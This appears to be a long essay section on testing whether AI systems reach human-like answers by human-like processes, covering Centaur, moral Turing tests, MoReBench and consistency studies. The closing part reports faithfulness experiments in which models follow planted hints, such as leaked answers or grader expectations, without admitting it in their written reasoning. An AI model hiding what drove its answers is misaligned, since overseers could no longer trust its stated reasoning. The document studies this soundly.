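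The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, probably because their training had never included text with the content blanked out. A model that had only lost information could still have guessed. So the test shows that the models normally use what participants saw, but not that a model needs this information to predict well.

### Giving one player another player's rewards

In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) separated these questions by simulating participants in a four-option bandit task, so the process behind every choice was known. In the clearest case, the simulated participants relied entirely on what they had learned from past rewards, apart from some random choices. Xie then trained several models, including the Llama model that underlies Centaur, to predict the participants' choices.

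Llama scored 0.39 when the text included the rewards, close to the 0.36 of the true process. Guessing would have scored 1.39. A second copy, trained without the rewards, scored 0.48, keeping about 92% of the first copy's advantage over guessing. Past choices carry information about past rewards, since a player who keeps choosing one option has probably been doing well with it.

Next, Xie kept each player's choices but swapped in another player's rewards. The true process then predicted the recorded choices very badly. Its score, where higher is worse, rose by 2.07, while Llama's rose by only 0.19. The two had predicted the original data almost equally well, but Llama depended far less on the rewards than the process it was imitating.

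This is a clear case of matching answers reached in a different way. It also shows what is missing from the tests that removed Centaur's instructions. Xie could make the same change to the model and to the process it imitated, but nobody has given human participants the altered texts that Centaur received. We therefore know that Centaur could work without most of the instructions, but not how much it differs from people in this respect.

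### Small changes in wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compared people's moral ratings with those of language models. They took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour and changed a few words in each so that it meant something different. For example, a person who tries to find a lost briefcase's owner became a person who tries to find its key. Some of the 374 participants rated the original versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and the others rated the new ones. Centaur and three other models rated both.

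Centaur's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original items and 0.61 on the reworded ones. The new wording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini by only 0.42. GPT-4o-mini rated looking for the briefcase's key at 3.7, about the same as looking for its owner, while people rated looking for the key slightly below zero.

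Schröder and colleagues concluded that language models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning. The evidence is strong for GPT-4o-mini and weaker for Centaur. Centaur's ratings of the old and new versions correlated more strongly than people's did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another analysis found that the rewording affected Centaur and people differently. People may also have skimmed. They gave an average rating of 1.8 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", perhaps because they expected to read "across".

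### Prediction and explanation

Other critics think that even a perfect match would not explain human behaviour. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks the basic limits of the human mind and behaves implausibly when an experimenter changes a task in simple ways. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. Bowers and colleagues add that if Centaur did behave like a person under such changes, psychologists still wouldn't know why people behave that way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could fit any data with regular patterns, including data that did not come from people.

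Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection that Centaur would predict anything. In one experiment, participants tried to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted the people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35% of the time, much like the original participants. This shows that Centaur is specialised in human behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the method could learn from other data.

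Centaur's creators do not seem to have replied to the critics point by point. They did not respond to questions for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, a Live Science article about Liu and Ding's study. In it, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said the study had not refuted the wider research programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

In later work, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected a larger set of experiments, with about 208,000 participants. The extra training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data. A model that had only memorised its training experiments would not have improved on new ones. But the result doesn't rule out a more general shortcut, since people may repeat their choices in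 the new experiments as they did in the old ones.

### A test of process or a wider test of behaviour

These failures can be read as showing that testers need to examine how a system reaches its answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues' highlighting exposed a problem that the usual test could not have revealed, however many photographs from the same collection it included. Testers also can't try every possible change, so knowing which features a system uses helps them predict where it will fail.

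On the other reading, the original tests were too narrow. Pfungst could not inspect how Hans reached his answers, so he changed who knew the answer and what Hans could see. Testing the X-ray models at other hospitals exposed their weakness without any analysis of what they relied on, and Schröder and colleagues needed only new sentences. Each failure showed in behaviour, so a broader agreement test could have caught it.

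For a system meant as a tool, the second reading is closer to the truth. A hospital needs to know whether a program will work on its own patients, and the most direct way to find out is to test it on them. But the choice of which changes to test usually depends on a guess about how the system reaches its answers. Pfungst suspected that Hans was responding to the questioner, so he tried questioners who did not know the answer.

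Tests of process can also be too narrow. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Griffiths and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on the measurements of process that had distinguished people from AI agents. The model then worked more like a person on the same tasks, but most of this improvement disappeared on different tasks. A developer could therefore train a model to pass a process test, just as Centaur's creators trained it to match human choices.

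The first reading is stronger when the claim is about human thought. A psychologist who offers Centaur as an account of how people decide is making a claim about process. Wider agreement makes that claim more plausible but can't establish it, because matching outputs show only weak equivalence. Oh and Gobet accept this about their own models, which they say explain nothing about how people make a choice. They propose using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so that psychologists can see how far their theories fall short.

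### When a different process is an advantage

A system can work differently from people without using a shortcut. AlphaGo Zero matched professional moves less often than a network trained on human games, but it was the stronger player. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a program to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot normally do. It achieved an area under the curve of 0.97. The program must have used features that doctors overlook, and its answers were right when checked against the patients' records.

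Even Centaur, whose process is unknown, has helped psychologists improve an explanation. Binz and colleagues used it to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit the data worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

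Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score improved to 71.7. The new formula fits about as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can read it. But it is paramorphic in Hoffman's sense, since a good fit doesn't show that people calculate a weighted average.

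## Moral judgement, where no outside check exists

Ryan Poplin's team could use patients' records to check whether its program had identified their sex correctly, even though eye doctors couldn't make that identification. No such records exist for moral judgements. If a nurse lies to a frightened patient, later events may show whether the patient recovered, but not whether the lie was wrong. Someone testing how well an AI system judges such cases has little to compare its answers with except people's judgements.

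Shared mistakes are harder to detect in ethics than in medicine because ethics has no outside check. Aristotle defended slavery. If a panel of philosophers who agreed with him had supplied the reference standard, a machine that condemned slavery would have lost points. People later rejected that view through argument and political struggle, but no single result refuted it as a biopsy can refute a diagnosis.

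### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). A judge questions a person and a machine about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Testers don't have to choose a moral theory first. A follower of Kant may care most about an agent's reasons and a utilitarian about the consequences of its actions, but both can serve as judges.

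As in Feigenbaum's contest, a machine could fail the indistinguishability test by giving better answers than people do. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge isn't told which is the machine and decides whether the person or the machine is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

They saw weaknesses in this version too. Matching an ordinary person may be too low a standard for a machine, and an overall comparison can hide one terrible answer among many good ones. The result also depends on the judge, who may favour a machine that shares their prejudices.

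### GenEth and the consensus of ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used ethicists as the reference panel. Their paper *GenEth* (2014) presented a program that works out general rules from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

One set of cases concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. Taking control is two points better on lane-keeping and two points worse on autonomy, and the ethicists judge that the car should do it. In another case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The two options now differ only on autonomy, and the ethicists judge that the car should leave the driver alone. From these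 two cases, the program infers that an action is preferable if it does better on lane-keeping, or if it is at most one point worse on lane-keeping and at most one point worse on autonomy. Each new case can refine the rule or add a duty.

Anderson and Anderson accepted that ethicists disagree about many things, but thought consensus was likely in many of the areas where people will probably use autonomous machines. They thought it was easier to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. They argued that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

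They evaluated the program with what they called an Ethical Turing Test, though it tested agreement rather than whether anyone could tell the machine from a person. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, which is 85% overall. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned its rules from. The program reproduces the verdicts on those cases by design, so on these questions the test mainly shows whether other ethicists agree with the people who supplied the verdicts. Only the remaining 40% tested whether the rules carried over to new cases.

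Anderson and Anderson noted that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and took this as evidence of a consensus. But the majority sometimes depended on the project's ethicist. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions must have had two disagreements, which split the four outside ethicists evenly.

They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson replied that this is a sensitive subject and that a machine is less likely to have to act on it. A designer can sensibly set that limit, but a machine can't always avoid a disputed question by doing nothing. A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine must either report a refusal to the doctor or not, and ethicists may disagree about which is right.

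*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a related criticism of MedEthEx, an earlier program by the Andersons and a colleague. MedEthEx learned from one medical ethicist, so at best it predicted what that ethicist would advise. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed a definite answer to every training case.

In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals. A system could pass through deception or poor reasoning, and the test might let it behave worse than it could. They proposed verification instead, in which designers build a transparent reasoning process that lets others reliably predict what the system will do.

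GenEth's design meets this demand better than its test does. Anyone can read its rules and trace each one to the cases behind it, which nobody can do with a large language model. Verification could show that a car follows its rules but not that the rules are right, so the Andersons still relied on ethicists to judge the rules themselves.

### What ordinary readers prefer

Language models are much easier to test in this way because they can discuss almost any moral question. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both versions of the moral Turing test (*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 2024). Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed its checks and were included in the final analysis.

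Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a university student wrote one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer to each question.

Before learning that a machine had written any of the passages, participants rated GPT-4's higher on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. The gap was largest for intelligence, where participants on average chose GPT-4's passage about three more times than the student's across the ten pairs. Ratings for compassion, emotion and bias did not differ clearly. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. The typical participant identified it seven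 times out of ten, so GPT-4 failed the indistinguishability test with the same passages that had passed the comparative test.

Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Style may also have affected the quality ratings, which is the argument of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Few of the acts were hard to judge, so the test measured how well verdicts were explained more than whether they were right.

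Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) used harder questions and a stronger competitor in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The competitor was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

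The headline overstates the result of the experiment, which included one expert and no expert judges. Dillion and colleagues recruited the raters online, according to Scientific American. The raters chose between finished texts, and nobody asked a panel of ethicists whether they would have given the same advice as the model. A reader may well prefer a clear, sympathetic answer to a dry one, even if most ethicists would reject the advice in it. Patients can also like a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug, but their illness may eventually reveal the mistake.

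Someone who doubts that moral experts exist may think the public is as good a reference panel as any. But then the result shows only that the model's advice is popular, not that the model has expert skill in ethics.

Even as a measure of public opinion, these ratings don't establish that a model judges acts as people do. In an experiment described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' predictions with the average ratings 940 people gave to 60 situations. The correlation was high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. A correlation can miss such differences because it mainly reflects whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

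Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) provide the nearest thing to an expert verdict in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas published in the newspaper after the model's release, and gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that it would match his style. Their raters included 17 ethics specialists, mostly academics with some clergy, who did not know where the advice came from.

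| Raters who chose between the two pieces of advice | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |

Only the online raters showed a statistically significant preference. Eleven of the specialists took part in this comparison, and their true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The other six rated single pieces of advice, and in that part of the study Meincke and colleagues found no significant difference in usefulness between the two sources, either overall or within any group. The results are compatible with specialists finding GPT-4's advice as good as Appiah's, noticeably worse, or noticeably better. The raters judged how useful the advice was, which differs slightly from whether it was morally right.

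In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues varied what 642 participants saw. Participants who were asked before reading any advice preferred a human adviser in 72.6% of cases. That share was 53.2% among those who read both pieces of advice and were told the source of each, and 46.3% among those who read both without being told. People's preferences therefore depended partly on whether they knew that a machine had written the advice, which has no bearing on whether the advice was right.

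### Moral performance and moral competence

People can give a good answer to a moral question by repeating what someone wiser has said. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues apply this point to machines in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), distinguishing performance from competence. For them, a model has moral competence only if it bases its morally appropriate outputs on morally relevant considerations.

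They think the difference matters in practice because competence would be the best evidence that a system will keep behaving well in new situations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that people who talk of models' "moral expertise" presume a capacity for which no tests exist. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

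Haas and colleagues identify three challenges in testing moral judgement in AI systems, one of which they call the facsimile problem. Language models learn from text that includes the standard moral dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them, so a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. They propose writing unfamiliar cases where imitation would fail, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a man both father and half-brother to the same child. They also want testers to repeat each case with different wording and in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in open-ended and multiple-choice form.

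Another challenge, moral multidimensionality, is that the right answer depends on many features of a situation. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest changing such features one at a time to see whether a model's answer changes with the relevant ones but not the irrelevant ones.

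The third challenge is moral pluralism, meaning that what counts as appropriate varies between cultures and areas of life. Writing cleverer questions cannot remove this difficulty. They suggest that developing tests of moral competence for particular cultures may take an international effort.

These are tests of behaviour, like Pfungst's experiments with Hans, and a model that passed many of them would show better evidence of competence than one that had only given good answers to familiar questions. But the tester has to decide in advance which features are morally relevant, so the tests still depend on a reference panel, which supplies the relevant considerations instead of the verdicts. Everyone can agree that the day of the week is irrelevant, but philosophers disagree about whether you should save a relative before a stranger, and a test that varied the family relationship would need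 someone to say how the answer should change.

### Stories that don't point out what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had already tried to measure more than verdicts. They compared moral judgement with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic.

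The researchers therefore divided moral reasoning into five tasks: picking out the facts that matter, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help. Six language models and 22 ordinary people did all five for 12 short stories from earlier research. The researchers kept the best human response to each story. Then 590 people recruited online compared pairs of responses without being told which came from models.

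No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any task, and every model did significantly better on at least one. But the published stories made the tasks easier by leaving out most irrelevant details and using words such as "steal" or "lie", which make the moral issue obvious. The models might also have seen the stories in training.

For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional moral philosophers and included the philosophers' best responses in the comparison. A new group of 586 people judged the pairs.

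The researchers analysed the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β based on its wins and losses. If the human responses have a strength of 0, the chance that a rater prefers a model's response to a human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 on the task of picking out what matters, which means a 58% chance of winning. The table shows the same calculation for the other competitors, where the difference from the human responses was significant.

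| Competitor | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

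On the new stories, three models did worse than ordinary people at picking out what matters, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing it. No model was clearly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues concluded that tidy stories make models look more competent than they are, because in real life an agent has to notice what matters before reasoning about it.

The result is a good reason to test models on untidy cases, but the differences are modest, and the second experiment changed several things at once. The new stories were unfamiliar as well as untidy, so the models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memorized examples. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

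The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any task, although the researchers had expected them to. Training in moral philosophy may not help people judge everyday dilemmas, or it may help in ways that raters without that training couldn't see. We can't tell which, because no outcome shows who was right. The MYCIN panel could at least tell a student from a specialist, which gave some reason to trust its ratings of the program. These raters gave no such reason, and they didn't agree strongly either. On average, about 73% of them sided with the majority on each comparison, compared with a little over 60% if groups of that size had tossed coins.

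### Philosophers' rubrics

One way around this problem is to have philosophers write down what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 dilemmas with rubrics by professional philosophers. In the published half, each dilemma has 10 to 30 criteria. A model writes a moral analysis of the dilemma, and another language model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. More important criteria count for more. Strong models typically score 60% to 75%, which many readers took as evidence that models reason poorly about morality.

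Zhu and Lazar (2026) disagree in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, although Lazar was also one of Kilov's co-authors. They point out that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might cover, while the models each wrote a single analysis. A single analysis can't include every consideration, and trying to include them all would probably make it worse. Zhu and Lazar instead had seven models do the philosophers' task and write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. The same automatic judge then checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

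| Model | Score of its open answers | Score of its own rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The three frontier models at the top gained between about 12 and 20 percentage points. So a consideration's absence from a model's analysis is only weak evidence that the model can't identify it. MoReBench's original scores partly measured how much a model includes when nobody asks for a complete list.

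The four small models complicate this conclusion. Their open answers were clearly worse than those of the frontier models, but their rubrics were about as good, and Mistral 7B's scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar suggest that models pick up most of the relevant moral ideas early in training, from huge amounts of text, and that later training determines how well they use those ideas in an answer. That would explain why the small models could identify the relevant ideas in a rubric but organised them less well in an open answer.

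The rubric task may also be too easy. A criterion such as "identifies everyone affected" suits almost any dilemma, and a lenient judge could match such criteria to many of the philosophers' points. A tester could check this by scoring a rubric the model wrote for a different dilemma. If that rubric still covered most of the philosophers' points, the high scores would be poor evidence that the model had understood the original dilemma. Under either explanation, good rubric scores don't show that a model can weigh the considerations and reach a sound conclusion, which is what someone asking for moral advice needs.

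Zhu and Lazar also found that points appearing only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those appearing only in the philosophers' rubrics by 2.26 to 1. Many of the points found only in the models' rubrics were about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to its conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. Without the category that covers practical wisdom and framing, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own than the models did. Zhu and Lazar accept that some readers won't count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

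They attribute much of the remaining gap to the wording of the philosophers' criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include, without favouring one line of argument. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the 44% of criteria that seemed to break this rule. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some criteria needed rewriting because they combined several demands, so a model could fail by missing one. But looser criteria will raise almost anyone's score, and a specific demand may be what an expert contributes. Two language models decided which of the experts' demands were too specific, and both scored higher as a result. The new version also separates models less well. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

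The main gap in MoReBench is the lack of a human score. Nobody has compared the models' analyses with ones people wrote under the same conditions, so, as Zhu and Lazar admit, a score of 60% could be better or worse than a person would get. The MYCIN team had the same problem until it also tested doctors. Zhu and Lazar also accept that their results don't show whether models reach moral judgements for the right kind of reasons. Reading a model's stated reasons wouldn't settle this, since they may not reflect how it reached the answer.

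### Do a model's judgements fit together?

Testers don't need a panel to check whether a model contradicts itself. If act A is worse than act B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' judgements have this property, called transitivity. A model that judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A can't be choosing the worse act from any fixed ranking.

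The researchers used seven values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of people's basic moral concerns: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Five models read descriptions of two acts, each of which violated a different value, and named the morally worse one. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. Each model judged all 21 pairs of values at six levels of severity, with the acts in both orders, giving 12 sets of judgements per model and 60 altogether.

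A model's probabilities can fit a ranking more or less closely, so Wasson and colleagues applied three tests.

| Requirement | Sets that met it (of 60) |
|---|---|
| A single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| A single ranking that it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
| Probabilities that could come from switching between several rankings | 13 |

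The last requirement allows for a model that reflects more than one moral outlook, as Haas and colleagues think a model with users around the world should. For any three values, it implies that

*P*(A worse than B) + *P*(B worse than C) − *P*(A worse than C) ≤ 1

Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C. Every ranking it uses must then rank A as worse than C, so it should always make that judgement too. If it makes that judgement only half the time, it meets the weakest requirement in the table but not this one.

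The models passed 36 sets out of 60, far more than chance would produce. Choosing at random in each of the 21 pairs would give a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts (2²¹ / 7!). So the models' judgements had some structure, but it was fragile. Wasson and colleagues compared each set with the one that presented the same pairs in reverse order. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the ranking changed or the judgements broke the rules differently. A change could be as small as two neighbouring values swapping places, but some were large. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven, but ranked it second least bad when the order was reversed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same results in both orders at three of the six levels of severity.

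The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, as studies of moral judgement often do. This gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people in an earlier experiment. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. A model could therefore appear to share people's values in an agreement test that pools answers this way, even though none of its separate sets of judgements follows the averaged ranking.

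All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method needs the probabilities of the first word or number. Reasoning might make their judgements more consistent. People's moral judgements also change with the order in which they read about the acts, and Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether order affects models more than people.

Models acting as agents can be unstable too. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts. In the most extreme case, rewording alone shifted how often a model took a given action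 by 99 percentage points.

They counted either action as acceptable if the model chose it consistently. They also checked whether raising the stakes moved a model's decisions steadily in one direction, and whether the model avoided an option that everyone involved considered worse. None of the nine models behaved coherently in all three jobs. Three scenarios are too few to show how unstable models are in general, but a tester who had tried only one wording of the chemical leak scenario could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model.

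Consistency is a minimum requirement, because a model that always treated disobedience as worse than physical injury would pass Wasson and colleagues' tests perfectly. The researchers leave others to decide which ranking a model should have, depending on where and for whom it works, and those people will have to rely on their own moral judgement.

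## Whether the process can be checked

Researchers can vary the input to a model and see how its answer changes, without looking inside it. Swapping the order of two acts or rewording a scenario, for example, exposed unstable moral judgements. People who think the process matters want more direct evidence of how a system reaches its answers. Researchers can look for it by reading the reasoning a model writes out or by studying the computation inside it. People disagree about whether either method reveals anything that better tests of behaviour would miss.

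### Changing one feature at a time

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. Anyone who looks only at the discount will rate them equally. Cherep and colleagues argue that the same happens with AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to act over many steps. They argue that testers should vary an agent's situation and watch how its actions change.

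They state the problem formally. Let *M* be an agent's score and φ a property the tester cares about, such as the agent's strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two agents can have the same *M* but a different φ. A behavioural test adds another measurement, *T*, taken from the agents' actions:

if φ(agent 1) ≠ φ(agent 2), then *T*(agent 1) ≠ *T*(agent 2)

For example, one customer service agent asks questions and works towards a solution, while another immediately offers every customer a refund. Both leave customers satisfied. If a tester sends them complaints that range from trivial to complicated, the first agent should need longer conversations for the complicated ones. The second agent's conversations will all be about the same length, which suggests that it follows a script.

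A tester can most easily infer what a system is responding to when only one feature differs between two runs. If the answer consistently changes when the tester repeats the comparison, the system is responding to that feature or to something that changed with it. If the answer changes with an irrelevant feature, like the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, the system is probably using a shortcut. If the feature is relevant and the answer stays the same, the system may be ignoring it. Haas and colleagues' proposed tests of moral competence follow the same logic.

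Cherep's group ran a shopping experiment in which software intercepted an online shop's pages and changed details such as prices, ratings and nudges (small prompts that steer a choice). The AI agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers. Price and rating are good reasons to choose a product, so responding to them is not in itself a fault.

The simpler process is sometimes better. Cherep and colleagues cite research on programs that make robots walk. A simple program that repeated a fixed rhythm without using sensor data scored about as well on the usual tests as programs that had learned to use it. When the sensors became noisy, the learned programs did much worse, while the simple one kept working.

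### What varied inputs cannot separate

A tester who changes one feature at a time can miss features that affect the result only when changed together. Suppose a program recommends treatment if a patient has either of two warning signs, and the test patient has both. Removing either sign alone doesn't change the advice, so the tester might conclude that the program ignores them. Removing both would reverse the advice. Ten yes-or-no features can occur in 1,024 combinations, and a tester who changes one at a time from a single starting case sees only 11 of them.

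Cherep and colleagues' definition is also hard to satisfy. To confirm that *T* separates every pair of agents with different strategies, a tester would need another way to identify their strategies. And no measurement of actions can separate two systems that act identically in every situation, such as the person and the lookup table in Block's thought experiment.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) uses a mathematical model of testing to prove that a tester learns less from a missing response than from a response. A system that answers two inputs differently must be able to tell them apart, but one that gives both the same answer may be unable to tell them apart or may be able to and still treat them alike. Tests of behaviour can therefore show that a system draws a distinction, but they can show that it lacks one only if the tester assumes that the system is cooperating.

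More varied tests would still be a large improvement on a single score. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a profile of each model that would record, for instance, whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether it gives in to a user who is confidently wrong. They warn that a model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly overconfident, so testers can't rely on its description of itself.

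### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test faithfulness, they can plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same design on 12 open-weight models:

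1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A different language model reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. In Anthropic's study, the rate was 25% for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Rates for the 12 models Young tested ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the rate across all 10,276 influenced answers was 69.7%.

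Young also scored the answers by a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagreed.

| Content of the hint | Influenced answers | Faithful, single judge | Faithful, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
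| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap of 43 percentage points for the expert hint is probably because a phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the single judge looked for reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion.

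DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader definition, and that the model may have changed. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

Some apparently unfaithful answers may also be coincidences. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. In those cases the hint would not have influenced the answer, so leaving it out of the reasoning would not be unfaithful. The hint about an earlier conversation changed the answer in only about 11% of attempts, so chance could account for a larger share of its switches than of those under other hints.

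*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, if a model writes that it chose option C because the attached data gave C as the answer, the tester has found a shortcut, but the tester learns much less from a sensible argument for C, because the model may still have used the shortcut.

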